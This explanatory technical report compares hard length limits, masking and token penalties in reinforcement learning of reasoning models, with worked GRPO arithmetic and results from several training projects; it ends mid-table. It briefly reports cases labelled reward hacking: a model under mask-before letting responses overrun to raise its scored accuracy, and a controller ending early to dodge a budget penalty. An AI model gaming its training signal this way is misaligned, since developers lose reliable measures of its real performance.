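# Hard length limits versus graded token penalties in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

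## How a length limit enters the training of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers make one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that already produces fluent text. During this training, the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text that are often only part of a word. Its response to a question is everything it writes, including the working.

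Responses range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so every training run has a length limit, a number of tokens (T) at which generation stops whether or not the model has reached an answer. A response that the limit cuts off before it ends by itself is called truncated. The run can count a truncated response as a failure, leave it out, or apply a length penalty that starts before the limit. This choice changes how much the model learns to write, and it is an open question whether an abrupt limit teaches a model to finish early or to rush to finish just before the limit.

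### One training step

According to Wolfe's *GRPO++*, most open-source reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In each training step, the current model answers every question in a batch several times, with some randomness so that the responses differ. Hugging Face's widely used training library defaults to eight responses per question, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation, while *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16.

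A checker then compares each final answer with the known right one. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning, so sound reasoning that ends in a slip scores the same as nonsense. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, while *DAPO* uses 1 and −1.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. A response's advantage is how much better it scored than the others for the same question:

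advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group of responses to that one question. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A positive sign makes the response more likely and a negative sign makes it less likely. For a group of G responses, the update maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ · advantageᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantageᵢ )

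where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the new model's probability of writing token t divided by the old model's. The clipping, usually with ε = 0.2, removes the incentive to move any probability very far in one step. The factor 1/|oᵢ| looks like harmless averaging. It is the source of a dispute about length.

One invented group of eight responses to a single question will carry the arithmetic from here on.

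| Response | Tokens if allowed to finish | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | right |
| B | 4,500 | wrong |
| C | 5,000 | right |
| D | 6,500 | right |
| E | 7,500 | wrong |
| F | 9,000 | right |
| G | 10,500 | right |
| H | 12,000 | wrong |

Suppose first that no length limit cuts off any of the eight responses, and that five are right and three are wrong. On the 0/1 scale the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77 and each wrong one has −1.29. On the −1/+1 scale the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.968, and the advantages are the same.

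Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) show in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that when k of the N responses in a group are right, each right response gets an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(N − k)). These values don't depend on the reward scale. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The scale does matter once a rule subtracts a fixed amount for length. A deduction of 1 removes the whole gap between right and wrong on the 0/1 scale but only half of it on the −1/+1 scale.

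### Why there is a limit

Training runs limit response length mostly to reduce waiting. In ordinary synchronous training, the update cannot begin until the last response in the batch has ended, and a few responses are far longer than the rest. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% of the responses in a batch of 512 finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run all the way to the limit. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Generation took 64% to 82% of each training step, with a larger share at higher limits. Only one response was still running for 46% to 82% of the generation time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the computing rate per GPU fell by more than 99% between the start and end of generation. The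 problem remains at very long limits. *BatchGen* (2026) reports runs in which the last eight or fewer responses out of 256, each past 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30% to 80% of generation time.

The group of eight shows why a limit is such an attractive fix. At T = 8,000 the limit stops F, G and H. The total number of tokens falls from 58,000 to 50,500, a saving of 13%. But if the eight responses run side by side at the same speed, the wait falls from 12,000 tokens to 8,000, which is a third. (Three truncated responses in eight is a high truncation rate. Zhao and colleagues found about 11% of responses beyond 8,000 tokens. The group exaggerates so that the effects are easy to see.)

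Developers could avoid the wait by training on responses from slightly older versions of the model. *Seer* (2025) notes that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges best and keeps rewards stable. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) points out that larger groups, with more responses per question, make the update steadier but also make a straggler more likely.

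Memory is the other constraint. The GPUs hold intermediate results for every token so far in an unfinished response, so many long responses at once can exceed their memory. The software that generates responses also has a fixed window, which must fit the question plus the longest permitted response. Fatemi and colleagues also describe dead ends in which a model repeats itself endlessly, so no limit would be long enough for it to finish.

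Length limits vary widely between projects. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists a limit of 24,000 tokens for Light-R1, whose responses settled at about 9,000, and 16,000 for DAPO, whose responses settled at about 5,000. DeepScaleR raised its limit in stages from 8,000 to 24,000, and performance improved at each stage. Skywork-OR1 used limits of up to 32,000. The default in Hugging Face's library is 256, which would cut off nearly any reasoning response, so anyone using it to train a reasoning model has to set a higher limit.

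### Why responses get longer

A length limit matters more because responses often grow longer during training. In the best-known case, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent over training. Some of the growth surely happens because longer thinking gets more answers right, and training reinforces the longer responses that succeed. But several groups have found growth beyond what this explains, which *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls length inflation.

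Liu and colleagues identify the factor 1/|oᵢ| as the cause. Because GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, the push on any single token shrinks as the response gets longer. In the group of eight, B and H are both wrong and both have an advantage of −1.29. Each of B's 4,500 tokens receives a downward push of 1.29/4,500, while each of H's 12,000 tokens receives 1.29/12,000, less than four tenths as much. Among the right answers, each token of A (3,000 tokens) gets 3.5 times the upward push of each token of G (10,500 tokens). Right answers therefore drift shorter and wrong answers drift longer.

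Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length and also drops the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school competition mathematics with both versions. Length rose along with reward in both runs, but under plain GRPO it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on test questions. They also found the same division by length in all five popular open-source codebases they checked for PPO, GRPO's predecessor, although PPO's own formula does not contain it. Because of this criticism, Hugging Face's documentation now advises against the original GRPO loss, and its library by default divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, as *DAPO* does.

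Fatemi and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. A longer response has a larger denominator, but it also has more terms in the sum above it, so the total does not simply shrink. They argue instead that when a response has a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ends it. The model becomes slightly less likely to stop at that point, so its responses get longer. A positive advantage has the opposite effect. They derive a similar result for PPO, which replaces the group mean with a learned prediction of the reward. In PPO's usual setting, the average loss on a failed response of n tokens is roughly proportional to 1/n, so longer failures have a lower loss. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5 and a cap of 20,000 tokens. Responses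 got longer as the loss fell, with no gain in accuracy.

Under both accounts, failures lengthen and successes shorten, but the accounts imply different fixes. If the averaging is the cause, a small change to the code removes the problem, whereas the push against stopping would remain after that change. The evidence from Liu and colleagues does not show which account is right, because Dr. GRPO alters two terms at once and length still rose under it. Both mechanisms seem likely to be real. A response that the limit stops contains no ending token, so F, G and H cannot contribute to the push against stopping once the limit has cut them.

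Fatemi and colleagues predict from their account that responses should get longer on questions the model keeps failing and shorter on questions it sometimes solves. They tested the second prediction on three sets of four competition problems, which the starting model solved 16% to 38% of the time. In every set, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. They also point out that right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, at 3,518 tokens against 11,519 for one small model on a standard mathematics test. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because hard questions produce both long responses and wrong ones.

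Neither mechanism explains why responses grow longer on questions where every advantage is zero. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions that the model already answered correctly every time at the start of training. GRPO gives no signal on these questions, yet responses to them grew longer, on both training and test questions. Hesitating and checking words also became more frequent, on easy and hard questions. The paper attributes this to spill-over, in which habits the model learns on hard questions carry over to easy ones because the same model answers both. The evidence is a correlation, but it is hard to see how else responses to questions with zero advantage could change.

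Responses do not always get longer during training, though. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that length behaves very differently under different algorithms and collapses under one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a run in which plain GRPO shortened responses to almost nothing. A rule for overlong responses therefore acts on a model whose responses may already be getting longer or shorter.

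### A toy accuracy curve and the four rules

To work out what a rule rewards, one needs some idea of what extra tokens buy. The simplest useful curve is

q(n) = 1 − exp(−n/s)

where q(n) is the chance of a right answer after n tokens and s measures how hard the question is. With s = 3,000, accuracy is 63% after 3,000 tokens and 86% after 6,000. The returns diminish quickly: going from 3,000 tokens to 4,000 adds about ten percentage points, and going from 6,000 to 7,000 adds about four. At T = 8,000 the limit hardly matters for this question, since accuracy there is already 93%. For a hard question with s = 12,000 it is only 49%, and doubling the allowance would raise it to 74%.

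The toy curve's shape has some empirical support. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) fits nearly the same curve to measured accuracy, with a ceiling below 100%, an s of about 1,000 tokens and an added error term. Other measurements differ from it for short and very long responses. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds an S-shape, with accuracy near zero until there is room for a whole solution, so cutting a response slightly short loses almost all the accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds that accuracy climbs from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grows from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then drops to 70.3% by 15,980. The toy curve never falls, so it overstates the accuracy of very long responses. It is only good enough for seeing which way a rule pushes response length.

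Four rules for long responses are in common use:

1. The zero-reward cutoff gives a truncated response the lowest task reward, 0 or −1 depending on the scale.
2. Masking, also known as overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the update, so that they push the model neither way.
3. A ramp penalty deducts nothing up to a threshold and then an amount that grows linearly up to the limit.
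4. A per-token charge deducts a little for every token from the first one on.

The rules differ in how they treat F, G and H. None of the three has given a final answer by token 8,000, so the checker cannot distinguish F and G, which were heading for right answers, from H, which was not. The cutoff counts all three as failures, while masking excludes them from the update. A ramp applies its full deduction to all three and, if its threshold is low enough, also deducts something from D and E, even though both finished in time. A per-token penalty applies to the whole group, counting 8,000 tokens for each of F, G and H and 3,000 for A.

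## Cutoffs that give an unfinished response no reward

Training runs apply the zero-reward cutoff by default, because the checker finds no final answer in a truncated response. The rule has three versions, which differ in how they treat correct answers beyond the limit.

In the version this report calls "cut and score", generation stops at T and the checker scores the text written so far. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the checker can extract a correct answer from the first L tokens, and 0 otherwise. A response can therefore earn the full reward if it has already written the correct answer but is still checking it when the limit arrives.

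Under "zero if late", the model finishes its response, but any response longer than T gets 0 even if the answer is right. *HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, does this with an adaptive budget instead of a fixed T. It multiplies an accuracy reward by a length reward, so wrong answers and right answers over the budget both get 0. If the two rewards were added instead, a right answer over the budget would still get 1.

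Under "minus one if late", every response longer than T gets −1, whatever its answer. On the 0/1 scale, a late response therefore scores lower than a wrong answer. On the −1/+1 scale, the two score the same, as they do under "zero if late" on the 0/1 scale.

With T = 8,000 and the 0/1 scale, the group of eight gets these advantages:

| Responses | No limit | Cut and score, or zero if late | Minus one if late |
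|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D (right, on time) | +0.77 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| B, E (wrong, on time) | −1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| F, G (right if allowed to finish) | +0.77 | −0.77 | −1.15 |
| H (wrong if allowed to finish) | −1.29 | −0.77 | −1.15 |

The mean reward under the zero cutoff is 3/8, or 0.375. F and G, which the update would have made more likely without a limit, now get the same downward push as H. The push against B and E weakens because the truncated responses lower the group mean. If late responses get −1 instead, the mean falls to 0, the same as the reward for a wrong answer. B and E, the wrong answers that finished on time, then have zero advantage, so the update no longer discourages them.

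Cut and score produces the same advantages here as zero if late, but the two differ in training. Zero if late loses most of the benefit of a limit, because the batch has to wait for H to end at 12,000 tokens. It also leaves an ending token in F, G and H. If Fatemi and colleagues are right that a negative advantage makes a model less likely to stop where it stopped, then zero if late makes long responses slightly less likely to end, the opposite of its purpose.

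### Finishing more often or answering better

A response beyond T always earns 0, so only finished responses add to the average reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, use this to split the expected reward on a question into two factors:

expected reward = P(length ≤ T) × P(right, given length ≤ T)

Five of the eight responses finish, and three of those five are right, so the average reward is 5/8 × 3/5 = 0.375, as before. Training can raise either the fraction of responses that finish or the accuracy of those that do. Suppose the model learns to finish F, G and H in time by rushing, and only one of them is right. The average reward rises to 8/8 × 4/8 = 0.5, but accuracy among finished responses drops from 60% to 50%.

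The Skywork project took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on mathematics in stages. Stage I had a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at the start. Training accuracy rose from the beginning, but the early gains came mainly from a steep fall in the share of responses cut off. Accuracy on finished responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then rose slowly.

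The fall in accuracy on finished responses probably looks worse than it was. Responses that used to run too long now finish, and these are disproportionately answers to hard questions, so accuracy on finished responses could fall even if the model got no worse at any question.

The test results support the milder reading. On AIME24, the 2024 papers of an American mathematics competition, He and colleagues let the Stage I model use up to 32,000 tokens. Its average response length had dropped from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and its accuracy was about the same as before training. Nothing in the test forced the model to be brief, so it had learned to write shorter responses during training.

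When the team raised the length limit T in Stages II and III, responses grew longer again and accuracy rose with them. A separate experiment compared a run that used T = 16,000 throughout with one that began at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 at step 540. In the second run, length and accuracy started rising immediately after the switch. Within about 500 more steps it had caught up with the first, at around 60% on AIME24, and it saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. The early tight limit does not seem to have damaged the model's ability to use a longer one.

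### Why a model stops short of the limit

Below the cutoff T, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 3,000 tokens or 7,900. Yet the Stage I model averaged 5,400 tokens on hard competition questions after training with a limit of 8,000. One explanation is that a model cannot control its response length exactly, so it needs a safety margin.

Suppose a policy aims at a length m, and the actual length is normally distributed around m with standard deviation d. Take accuracy from the toy curve at the length aimed for, q(m) = 1 − exp(−m/s). The expected reward is

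q(m) × Φ((T − m)/d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the second factor is the chance of finishing in time. Aiming longer raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best aim is where the proportional gain from one more token equals the proportional loss:

q′(m)/q(m) = φ(z) / (d · Φ(z)), with z = (T − m)/d

where φ is the normal density. For s = 3,000, T = 8,000 and d = 1,000, the two sides balance at just under 6,000 tokens. There, 100 more tokens would raise accuracy by about 0.5% of its value and cut the chance of finishing by about the same proportion. The expected reward is 0.85. Aiming exactly at the limit would give 0.47, because half of the responses would run over.

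The same calculation for other cases, with T = 8,000 throughout and aims rounded to the nearest hundred tokens:

| Question | Spread d | Best aim, zero reward | Best aim, minus one if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3,000 | 500 | 6,800 | 6,600 |
| s = 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| s = 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,100 | 4,400 |
| s = 12,000 (hard) | 1,000 | 6,400 | 5,800 |

The margin depends much more on the spread than on the question's difficulty. Making the question four times harder moves the best aim by 400 tokens, while halving the spread moves it by 800. In this analysis, finishing early helps only because it lowers the risk of overrunning, so a model that becomes better at judging its own length should write more under the same limit.

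In the toy model, a cutoff also does little to reduce waste on easy questions. With s = 500, accuracy passes 99% by 2,500 tokens, but the best length to aim for is still about 4,300. The extra tokens add less than one percentage point, so training encourages them only slightly, but it doesn't penalize them.

A hard limit can discourage token use below T if several questions share it. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model answers a series of problems in one window, and any problem it has not finished when the window closes scores zero. Tokens spent on an early problem may therefore leave too few for a later one. For two questions with s = 3,000 and a shared window of 8,000 tokens, an even split gives 74% accuracy on each. Spending 6,000 tokens on the first raises its accuracy by 13 points but lowers the second's by 25. The paper contrasts this with a per-token penalty,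 which reduces reward for every added token, whereas longer reasoning in a shared window reduces reward only if it keeps the model from answering another problem.

Giving late responses a reward of −1 widens the safety margin, as the table shows, but it can also make guessing better than continuing to reason. Suppose a response has reached token 7,000 without an answer. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a finished answer would be right 90% of the time. A guess made now would be right 10% of the time. Under the zero cutoff, continuing is worth 0.45 and guessing 0.10, so continuing is better. With the −1 penalty, continuing is worth 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, so guessing is better. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trains a controller to steer a separate reasoning model, describes the same incentive for over-budget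 penalties in general. The controller can avoid the penalty by ending early on questions it has not solved. To discourage this, the paper proposes lowering the reward of a wrong answer further when much of the budget is left.

### Using the cutoff to shorten reasoning

Some groups shorten responses by setting the limit well below the model's usual response length. Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 past competition questions with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000, and stated the current limit in the prompt. Each round started from a checkpoint of the previous one. They chose the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on a validation set, so their small accuracy losses are partly due to this selection.

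For the two smaller models, tightening the limit in steps worked better than going straight to 2,000 tokens. With DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the stepped approach gave 63.2% average accuracy, against 61.7% for going straight there, at nearly the same response length. It did not recover any accuracy for QwQ-32B, a much larger model.

When allowed 32,768 tokens at test time, all three models often went past the limit they had trained under. The smallest averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME24 after training with a 2,000-token limit. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still think at length when a question is hard. Another possible explanation is that the model learned little about such questions under the cutoff, because when all 16 responses to a question overrun, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

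This problem is common. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 responses scored zero for nearly half of the questions. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME24 kept falling as responses got shorter. The team thinks the cutoff itself is harmless and the fault lies in how GRPO handles the resulting rewards, so they made three changes.

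The first change was to the normalisation. By the formula in the previous section, a lone right answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or 3.87, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. A tight limit makes lone successes more common, so a short and possibly lucky answer can get the larger advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues still subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which brings the ratio between the two advantages below two. Accuracy then recovered after about 100 steps and ended around three points above plain GRPO at the same length.

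They also raised the upper clipping bound. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but many of those were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Finally, they replaced questions whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

With all three changes, the average length in the training batches fell quickly and then rose to make fuller use of the 4,000 tokens. Without the last change, it stayed near 2,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the low plateau to easy questions, which had come to make up nearly 40% of the batch and, they argue, trained the model to be too brief. This seems inconsistent with their own formula, in which a group of answers that are all correct has zero advantage and so contributes nothing to the update. The rise may also come from the change in the batch itself, because easy questions get the shortest answers and removing them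 raises the average length even if the model has not changed.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the downward push on unsuccessful responses. It gives a response a reward of 1 if it is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. Because it does not subtract the group mean, the update makes the correct short responses more likely and ignores the rest. This amounts to training the model to imitate the best of its own recent responses. In the group of eight, with the limit at 8,000 tokens, the method would reinforce A, C and D and ignore the other five.

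Responses shortened as much as in the other projects, so a model can learn brevity without being penalised for overruns. Fresh examples did matter. When the team trained on a fixed set of filtered responses and renewed it only after the equivalent of 50 steps, responses shortened modestly and accuracy fell substantially. When the team divided each response's contribution to the update by its own length, length and accuracy both collapsed to near zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch fixed this. Since this method only raises the probability of responses and never lowers it directly, the collapse fits the claim that averaging over length favours short correct answers.

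The table gives average response length and accuracy before and after training. Each project used its own set of mathematics tests, so the accuracy figures can be compared only within a project. The *DLER* accuracy figures are plain averages over its five tests.

| Project | Starting model | Training limit | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4,000 to 2,000 | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8 → 57.4 |
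| Hou and colleagues | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 4,000 to 2,000 | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7 → 63.2 |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 4,000 to 2,000 | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6 → 82.4 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4,000 | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7 → 56.7 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 4,000 | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0 → 69.7 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Nemotron, 8B | 6,000 | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4 → 73.4 |
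| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 3,500 | 10,178 → 2,186 | 59.0 → 59.9 |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3,500 | 8,199 → 2,454 | 73.3 → 72.8 |

Responses became much shorter for every model, but the effect on accuracy depended on the starting model. Accuracy held steady or rose in the distilled models, which had learned by copying DeepSeek-R1's responses and had not yet had reinforcement learning of their own. It fell by two to three points in DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B, which had already had that training. Nemotron's average accuracy stayed about the same, but its score on AIME24, the hardest test, fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Reinforcement learning tends to improve distilled models anyway, and this improvement probably offset some accuracy loss from the tight limit.

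How tight the limit can be depends on the questions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly at a limit of 3,000 tokens and hardly at all at 3,500, compared with 4,000. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The lowest substantially harmed complex reasoning, and the highest gave better results with only moderately longer responses. Those runs also included a separate reward for brevity, so they do not isolate the cutoff's effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained for a further 150 steps with a limit of 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually solved and 4,000 for the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this saved another 10% of tokens but lowered the AIME24 score by 1.7 points.

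### Whether pushing down F and G is a mistake

DAPO argues that a cutoff penalises sound reasoning just for its length, which adds noise to training. Zhao, Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection about correct answers that run slightly over the limit, and credit much of their advantage over *ThinkPrune* to filtering out such responses instead of penalising them. But they also changed the normalisation and removed another term from the loss, so the comparison does not show how much the filtering contributed.

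Whether it is a mistake to make F and G less likely depends on how many tokens users will allow. Under the two-factor identity, a cutoff maximises accuracy within T tokens. If users will allow 8,000 tokens, F would have failed for them too, so making it less likely is correct. If they will allow 32,000, F would have given them a right answer, and training has made the model less likely to produce it.

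Skywork's developers accept that the negative advantages may introduce bias, but argue that it did no lasting harm. When He and colleagues left truncated responses out of the update, accuracy with 32,000 tokens was no better than under the plain cutoff. The cutoff also made responses shorter, and the later stages still raised accuracy. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and the 30 questions of AIME24, and it depends on later stages with a higher limit. The models trained for brevity had no such stages. Skywork's mathematics model and the *DLER* model started from the same distilled model, but Skywork's reached 69.8% on AIME24 after its limit had risen, while the *DLER* model, held to 4,000 tokens, stayed at 55.6%. The two projects also differ in data and amount of training, so the limit accounts for only part of the gap.

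## Leaving overlong responses out of the update

Masking avoids the problem with F and G by setting the advantage of every truncated response to zero, so the update doesn't make the response's tokens more or less likely. Other projects took the idea from *DAPO*. Hugging Face's library has a setting for masking, which is off by default, and its documentation describes masking as good practice for stability, citing the DAPO paper.

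### Masking before or after the group average

A truncated response can still affect the update after masking, because GRPO compares every response with the group average. He and colleagues tested two forms of masking. Mask-after counts truncated responses as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation, then drops them from the update. Mask-before excludes them from the mean and standard deviation as well as the update.

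With T = 8,000, mask-after has the same mean (0.375) and standard deviation (0.484) as the zero-reward cutoff. Mask-before uses only responses A to E, three of which are correct, so its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.490.

| Responses | Zero-reward cutoff | Mask-after | Mask-before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D (right, on time) | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.82 |
| B, E (wrong, on time) | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.22 |
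| F, G, H (truncated) | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages in the mask-before column sum to zero, so the update only shifts probability among the finished responses. In the mask-after column they sum to +2.32, so the finished responses as a whole become more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, the overlong ones become less likely even though they are left out of the update.

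### When running over beats answering

A response that has reached token 7,500 without an answer might either answer now, with a chance c of being right, or continue and hit the limit. Under mask-before, hitting the limit gives an advantage of 0. Answering gives 0.82c − 1.22(1 − c) on average, which is positive only if c is above 60%, the accuracy of the finished responses in the group. So a response with a 50% chance of being right gets a higher average advantage by hitting the limit than by answering.

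Under mask-after the threshold is 37.5%, the average of the whole group. Under the cutoff there is no threshold, because running over earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so answering can only help. Over many steps, an update that makes wrong answers less likely and ignores overlong responses leads the model to act as if it were applying the threshold, though it makes no such calculation while it writes.

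The two thresholds also move in opposite directions as training goes on. Suppose the model now finishes only when it is fairly sure, so that 80% of its responses run over and 90% of the rest are right. The mask-before threshold has climbed to 90%, which discourages even more answers and so reinforces the trend. The mask-after threshold has fallen to 18% (0.2 × 0.9), which encourages answering again and so limits the trend.

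The algebra gives the size of the brake. Let p be the chance that a response finishes in time and a the accuracy of finished responses, so that the expected reward is p × a, as in the identity from the previous section. Write ∇ for the direction of change in the model that raises a quantity fastest. If the update covers only finished responses and subtracts a baseline b from each reward, then its average direction, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

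∇(p·a) − b·∇p = p·∇a + a·∇p − b·∇p

Mask-before uses b = a, and mask-after uses b = p·a. The zero-reward cutoff updates on every response, so its baseline cancels out. The results are:

- zero-reward cutoff: p·∇a + a·∇p
- mask-after: p·∇a + (1 − p)·a·∇p
- mask-before: p·∇a

All three rules push equally hard towards better answers among the finished responses, but they differ in how hard they push towards finishing. The cutoff applies that second push in full, mask-before removes it, and mask-after keeps a fraction of it equal to the truncation rate. That fraction is three eighths in the group of eight, but only 5% if 5% of responses overrun. Under mask-after, responses can therefore drift longer until enough of them hit the limit for the push to matter.

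### Better finished answers from a worse model

The ablation by He and colleagues fits this closely. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 16 responses per question, and either no masking, mask-after or mask-before. Under mask-before, accuracy on finished responses rose steadily, without the early drop seen with the cutoff, but the truncation rate also rose and overall training accuracy fell. The mask-after results were between the other two. Like the cutoff, mask-after showed a sharp early drop in accuracy on finished responses while overall accuracy rose.

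He and colleagues describe the mask-before result as a form of reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score in a way its developers didn't want. The label doesn't quite fit, because the model didn't fool the checker or exploit a loophole in the scoring. It became more accurate on the responses that counted, which is what mask-before optimises, and nothing in the update discouraged the other responses from exceeding the length limit.

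Neither form of masking beat the plain cutoff on AIME24 with 32,000 tokens. The team suggests that mask-before failed to help because the growing truncation rate reduced its effective batch size. They dropped masking from their final recipe.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same failure with PPO, where the learned prediction of the reward comes from a second model called the critic. The equivalent of mask-before is to hide truncated responses from the critic as well as from the update. The critic then learns to predict the reward of finished responses only, and the paper proves that with an accurate critic the update maximises reward conditional on finishing. (The mask-before formula above is the same result.)

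Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 generated programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered overlong responses out of both the policy update and the critic's training, the reward of finished responses improved, but the truncation rate approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three runs filtered the policy update but trained the critic on every response, which is the PPO version of mask-after. That run still had a burst of truncation and a drop in reward near step 160, and they needed two further changes to the critic's training to make it stable. The limit was four times the one in the Skywork experiment and the task was code, so runaway truncation under mask-before doesn't seem specific to short limits or to mathematics.

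Masking can also leave too little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from failed training runs, describes a run in which many responses were legitimately long and often hit the limit. Masking discarded most of the batch, and the few responses left in each group tended to have the same score, so their advantages were zero. The reward went flat for no reason visible in the training loss. Raising the limit so that the long responses could finish fixed the problem.

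Groups can contribute nothing to the update even when the truncation rate isn't extreme. Suppose each response in a group of eight finishes with probability 5/8, and 60% of finished responses are right. Under mask-before, about 12% of groups don't have both a right and a wrong finished response, so they contribute nothing. If the chance of finishing drops to 1/4, that share rises to 60%. Under mask-after, it would be 27% at the same finishing rate, because a single right answer still scores higher than the truncated responses, which count as zeros.

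### Evidence that masking helps

*DAPO* provides the best-known result in favour of masking. It trained a 32-billion-parameter base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. Plain GRPO with a penalty for truncated responses reached 30% on AIME24. Masking those responses raised the score to 36%, and the paper reports that training became much more stable. DAPO computes advantages over the whole group, so this is mask-after.

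Six points is a large gain for a one-line change, but it is less than two questions out of 30. The score averages 32 attempts at each question, though the paper gives only one final score per configuration. The filter was also the first of several additions, and it might have added less to a recipe that already had the others.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study because it tests masking at four length limits. The Nvidia team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage they compared masking with a negative reward for truncated responses. Both versions started from the previous stage's masked model, and the tests always allowed 32,000 tokens.

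Masking gave a notable benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of responses exceeded at the start of training. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking was better. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit to noise, because a penalty can mislead the model less when the limit cuts off fewer responses. They attribute the reversal at 32,000 to token efficiency, because the penalty teaches the model to write concisely enough to fit the limit.

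They also tested the two versions of the last stage with 64,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME24, AIME25 (the 2025 papers of the same competition) and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

| Final stage | Tokens allowed in the test | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With masking | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
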